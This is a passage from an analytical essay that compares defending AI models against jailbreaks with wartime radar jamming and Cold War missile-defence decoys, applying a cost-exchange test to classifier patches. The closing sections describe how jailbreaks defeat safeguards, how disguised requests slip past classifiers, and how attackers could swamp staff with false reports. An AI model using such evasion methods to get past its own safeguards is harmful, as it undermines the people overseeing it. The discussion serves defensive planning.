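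Britain chose the night, the target and the size of the force, and could wait until the Sicily operation was safe. AI providers lack that control because their attackers decide when to attack. A provider may not recognise the most dangerous request until after the model has answered it, so if it saves its best defence for that request, it may deploy it too late.

Attackers used Window to defeat German radar, as they now use jailbreaks to defeat a model's safeguards. A provider that discovers a jailbreak is therefore in much the same position as Germany after Hamburg. The Germans recovered partly by using methods that didn't depend on the blinded radars. These were working within weeks, long before the new equipment was ready. A provider can prepare similarly by having a second safeguard that doesn't rely on the first, such as tighter access to dangerous capabilities. It also needs staff who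 are free to study how its classifiers might fail, whereas Göring forbade his experts to do such research on radar.

A provider can also run a new classifier only in offline monitoring, which gets some use out of it without revealing much. But when people are already using a jailbreak to get help with a biological weapon, the provider should use the classifier to block requests, even if attackers learn from being blocked.

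## Missile defence and decoys: the cost of one more attack

Foil strips cost very little, but Germany needed a new radar to see past them. Missile defence planners faced a similar imbalance in the Cold War. A missile can release balloons that look like its nuclear warhead, and a defender who can't tell them apart may have to shoot at them all. Planners needed a way to decide whether to keep adding to a defence that an attacker could overcome so cheaply.

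### Nitze's test

President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) paid for research into stopping nuclear missiles in flight. His arms control adviser, Paul Nitze, explained the thinking behind it in a speech on 20 February 1985 (Office of the Historian, *Editorial Note*). Nitze said that year that any new defence had to be "cost effective at the margin", so cheap to expand that "the other side has no incentive to add additional offensive capability" (quoted in Costlow, 2022, *A Curious Criterion*).

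In May 1985, Reagan's directive *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* made it official policy that stopping each additional missile must cost the United States less than the missile cost the Soviet Union. Critics feared that an American defence would lead the Soviet Union to build many more missiles, but a defence that met this requirement would make the build-up pointless. Reagan called this "much more than an economic argument", because the aim was to discourage an arms race. He also required that a defence be able to survive an attack on itself.

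The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender must spend to cancel an extra dollar of the attacker's spending. A defence passes Nitze's test if the ratio is below 1. If an attacker adds a missile for $20 million and the defender needs two interceptors at $70 million each to stop it, the ratio is 7 and the defence fails. Both prices come from the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of whether the United States could stop a North Korean attack. The society also expects the current US system to cost about $90 billion in total, but the test doesn't count money already spent, so the system could still pass if each further interceptor were cheap enough.

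Supporters of SDI disputed the estimates more than the principle. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that Soviet countermeasures would be more expensive and probably less effective than critics claimed. It cited what it called perhaps the most extreme estimate, a Soviet claim that an efficient set of countermeasures would cost only 1–2% as much as the defence, which would make the defence 50 to 100 times as expensive. Costlow points out that Nitze wrote his criteria for systems that nobody had yet developed, so any cost ratio calculated then was largely guesswork.

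A defence can be worth having even if it fails the test. A single nuclear explosion over a major city could kill a million people, and $140 million is a very low price for preventing that. A rich country may also be able to outspend a poor one seven to one. But the American Physical Society warns that interceptors meant for North Korean missiles give China a reason to build more missiles of its own, which is the kind of response Nitze wanted to avoid.

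### How a balloon can hide a warhead

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) burns its engines for three to five minutes. Its warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes and falls back through the atmosphere in about a minute. The US Ground-based Midcourse Defense system tries to hit the warhead while it coasts. An interceptor rocket releases a "kill vehicle", which steers into the warhead and destroys it by the force of the collision.

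The middle phase gives the defender the most time, but decoys also work best then. With no air to slow light objects more than heavy ones, a balloon follows the same path as a warhead. The atmosphere strips the balloons away only about ten seconds before the warhead explodes. A defender who waited until then to intercept could protect a city or a military base, but not a whole country.

*Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded that the planned US missile defence system would fail against even a limited attack from a country that had only recently built long-range missiles. One simple decoy is a balloon of aluminium-coated plastic film, which can look like a warhead to radar, infrared sensors and cameras.

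The attacker can also disguise the warhead as a decoy by putting it inside a balloon, so the decoys don't have to look exactly like a warhead. Giving each balloon a different shape, coating and temperature makes the warhead even harder to identify, because no single object stands out. The kill vehicle has little time to tell the objects apart. It first detects them as points of light about a minute before impact and can't make out their shapes until the last few seconds.

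Much of the dispute over this argument is about the attacker's skill. A panel member explains in the Nautilus Institute's *Countermeasures to the Proposed US National Missile Defense System* that the panel assumed a country's countermeasures would be about as advanced as its missiles. One critic objected that this assumption put no upper limit on what the attacker could do. A decoy balloon is easy to build, but making it inflate properly in space and fool several kinds of sensor may take flight tests, which other countries can watch.

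US intelligence agencies were closer to the panel's view. In 1999 they judged that new missile powers would probably have countermeasures by the time they tested their missiles, and that Russia and China were probably willing to sell the technology. North Korea's record since then partly supports both sides. In June 2024 it claimed to have tested a missile with three warheads and a decoy, but video from the South Korean military suggests that the test failed.

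### Twenty interceptors for one warhead

Suppose an interceptor has a 0.8 chance of destroying the object it aims at. If the defender fires two at the same object and they succeed or fail independently, both miss with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the chance of destroying it is 0.96. If the attacker adds nine convincing decoys, the defender needs 20 interceptors, two for each of the ten objects, to keep the same 0.96 chance of destroying the warhead.

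At $70 million per interceptor, the cost rises from $140 million to $1.4 billion. Each balloon decoy therefore costs the defender another $140 million, and the defence would pass Nitze's test only if a balloon cost the attacker more than that.

The defender can save interceptors by accepting more risk or by learning to recognise decoys:

| What the defender does against one warhead and nine decoys | Interceptors | Chance of destroying the warhead |
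| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognises the warhead and fires two at it | 2 | 96% |
| Fires two at every object | 20 | 96% |
| Fires one at every object | 10 | 80% |
| Fires one at each of two objects chosen at random | 2 | 16% |
| Rules out six decoys correctly and fires two at each remaining object | 8 | 96% |
| Does the same, but has a 10% chance of ruling out the warhead by mistake | 8 | 86% |

Ruling out decoys saves far more than buying interceptors, but mistakes in identifying decoys limit how well this can work. In the last row, even perfect interceptors would leave a 10% chance of disaster.

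Another way to save interceptors is to fire one at each object, see which objects survive and fire again only at those. This would take 12 interceptors on average instead of 20. But the defender must quickly confirm whether an object has been destroyed, and the US military has never tested its system this way.

The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that interceptors fail independently. Suppose half of an interceptor's failures come from a design fault that affects every interceptor in the same attack. Two interceptors then succeed 89% of the time instead of 96%, and firing more cannot raise the success rate above 90%, because the fault disables all of them in 10% of attacks.

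### The officials' reply and the 2025 assessment

The American Physical Society published its study in 2022 and revised it in 2025. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reports that the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disagreed with the first edition's conclusion. The Pentagon's testing office was also more favourable, finding that the system, with all its planned sensors, had shown it could defend the country against a few missiles with "simple countermeasures".

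The society concluded in 2025 that the system could not be relied on against more than the simplest attacks during the next 15 years. This is consistent with the testing office's verdict, since both allow for some success against a few missiles with simple decoys. Neither settles how soon North Korea could build more complex decoys. The physicist Steve Fetter worked on both the society's study and the earlier one, so the two aren't entirely independent.

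Officials have little basis in the test record for confidence against good decoys. The interceptors hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024. If each shot had that 55% chance and the shots were independent, firing four at one target would give a 96% chance of at least one hit, and firing five would give 98%. The military plans to fire four or five at each object it can't identify. It has 44 interceptors, so one warhead and ten decoys could use up all of them.

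Even 55% is probably too optimistic for a real attack. In every successful test, the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. When tests included decoys, the decoys were much brighter or dimmer than the warhead, and engineers had programmed the interceptor to use that difference. As of 2021, no test had included the more complex countermeasures that the testing office considers necessary for realism.

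The Pentagon is developing a new interceptor that carries several kill vehicles, so one rocket could attack several objects. It expects to spend $18 billion on 31 of these interceptors, or about $580 million each. At that price, each interceptor would need at least nine kill vehicles to bring the cost per object below $70 million. The $18 billion includes development, so further interceptors would cost less and might do better on Nitze's test.

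### Interceptors in orbit

A defender could avoid the decoy problem by destroying the missile before it releases its warheads and decoys. An interceptor has only a few minutes to reach the missile, so the interceptor must already be nearby. One proposal is to keep interceptors in orbit, but most of them are out of range at any moment because they circle the Earth.

The American Physical Society estimates that stopping ten liquid-fuelled North Korean missiles launched together would take about 5,500 orbiting interceptors, or 550 per missile, if commanders had 30 seconds to decide whether to fire. The initial cost would be $100 billion to $180 billion. If the attacker added one more $20 million missile, the defender would have to spend about 1,000 times as much to match it. Solid fuel burns faster, so stopping ten solid-fuelled missiles would take 36,000 interceptors.

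Cheaper rockets would help, but probably not enough. The society estimates that SpaceX's Starlink satellites cost about $3 million per tonne, including launch. If the military could build and launch interceptors at the same price, 5,500 of them would cost about $10 billion, or $1 billion per attacking missile, which is a cost-exchange ratio of 50.

President Trump said in May 2025 that a new national missile defence system, the "Golden Dome", would cost $175 billion and be ready before the end of his term, according to Science News' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' plan has a major obstacle*. That is near the top of the society's estimate of the cost of stopping ten liquid-fuelled missiles from orbit.

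### When more spending favours the defender

The cost-exchange ratio describes one more step by each side, and it can change as both spend more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled ground invasions and attacks on software. In both models, extra investment by the two sides helped the attacker at first and the defender later.

In a ground war, a small defending army can't guard a whole border, so an attacker can concentrate on a weak point. If both armies keep growing, the defender may eventually have enough troops to hold every section. With software, an attacker needs a flaw the defender hasn't fixed. When both sides search harder, the attacker finds more unfixed flaws at first, but a defender who keeps searching may find nearly all the flaws in the software.

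A simplified version of the software case shows the turn. Suppose a program has ten flaws, both sides find the same share of them independently, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If each side finds a flaw with probability p, the attacker has that flaw and the defender has missed it with probability p(1 − p). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is:

1 − [1 − p(1 − p)]^10

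| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

The attacker gains until each side finds half the flaws, and then the defender gains.

This result holds only if the number of openings is limited and fixes last. If the program had 1,000 flaws instead of ten, an attacker would almost certainly have a usable one even when both sides found 99% of them. The defender would also fall behind if each fix created new flaws, or if attackers could add openings as fast as the defender closed them. Decoys let a missile attacker add something like new openings. Each new balloon is another object to destroy, and destroying it uses up an interceptor. More spending by both sides therefore doesn't favour the defender unless some of the money buys a better way to recognise the warhead.

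### What carries over to jailbreaks

A jailbreak variant can be as cheap as a decoy balloon, but a classifier, unlike an interceptor, isn't used up when it blocks one, so an attacker can't exhaust it by sending more prompts. If answering a request costs the provider one cent and screening adds 1% to that, roughly what Anthropic reports for its newest system, screening 1,000 variants costs the provider 10 cents. If the attacker pays 10 cents for each attempt, the same variants cost $100, so the cost-exchange ratio (the defender's cost divided by the attacker's) is 0.001.

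However, attackers could overwhelm the provider's staff with false jailbreak reports, much as decoys use up interceptors. If someone sent 400 reports and each took two hours to check, one employee would need 20 weeks to check them all. A provider should therefore use software to sort reports before people read them.

The main ongoing drawback of a provider's defences is that they block harmless requests. In missile defence, shooting down a decoy wastes money but hurts nobody. A provider must distinguish millions of ordinary requests from dangerous ones, and each ordinary request it wrongly blocks affects a real user. This happens even when nobody is attacking.

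Suppose a patch wrongly blocks 10,000 requests a day and each block costs the user 10 cents' worth of time, for a total of $365,000 a year. Suppose also that an attacker can find a new technique for $14,200, FAR.AI's lower-bound estimate for the best-protected models, and that each new technique requires another such patch. Each patch then costs users about 26 times as much per year as the attacker spent, so by Nitze's test the provider shouldn't deploy it. But if the patch stops 450 attempts a day, it costs users only about $2.20 per attempt stopped, which is a low cost if the attempts seek help with a weapon.

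Nitze's test is therefore a poor rule for deciding whether to patch. It was meant to discourage an opponent from building more weapons, but many people will look for jailbreaks whatever the provider does. The provider should compare a patch's drawbacks with the harm it prevents. It is still useful to judge each additional patch separately, as Nitze's test does, because the tenth patch may block many more harmless requests than the first while stopping fewer attacks.

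Jailbreak classifiers, like missile defences, work better when they can tell real threats from decoys. Lowering a classifier's threshold is much like firing at every balloon, because it blocks more harmless requests along with the harmful ones. The hardest jailbreaks to stop look harmless, like a warhead hidden inside a balloon. When Amazon's researchers asked Fable 5 to fix code instead of reviewing it for security problems, their request looked like ordinary programming. A classifier that can use more evidence, such as the whole conversation or the model's internal activity, may catch some of these cases without blocking more programmers.

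A second classifier trained on the same examples as the first may miss the same disguised request, just as a second interceptor may be fooled by the same decoy. A provider that tests a patch only on the reported jailbreak learns as little as a missile tester who already knows which object is the decoy. Providers have much less excuse for easy tests, because a missile intercept test costs $200 million to $300 million, while a provider can try thousands of jailbreak variants for a small fraction of that.

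Missile defence must be nearly perfect because a single warhead can destroy a city. Against ten missiles, a defence that stops each one 96% of the time stops all ten only 66% of the time (0.96^10). Most jailbreaks do far less damage, so a patch that stops nine attacks in ten is well worth having. But a provider facing a universal jailbreak for biological weapons is in a position closer to the missile defender's, and it may be safer to withhold the capability than to rely on a classifier.

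It is less clear whether jailbreaks will reach Garfinkel and Dafoe's later stage, in which more spending favours the defender. Possible prompts are practically unlimited, but there may be far fewer basic techniques. If each patch blocks a whole technique, providers could eventually cover most of them. They might still stop early, because closing the last gaps would block too many harmless requests. A new model can also have new weaknesses that neither side has found, so a provider that replaces its models every few months may keep returning to the stage where extra effort helps attackers more.
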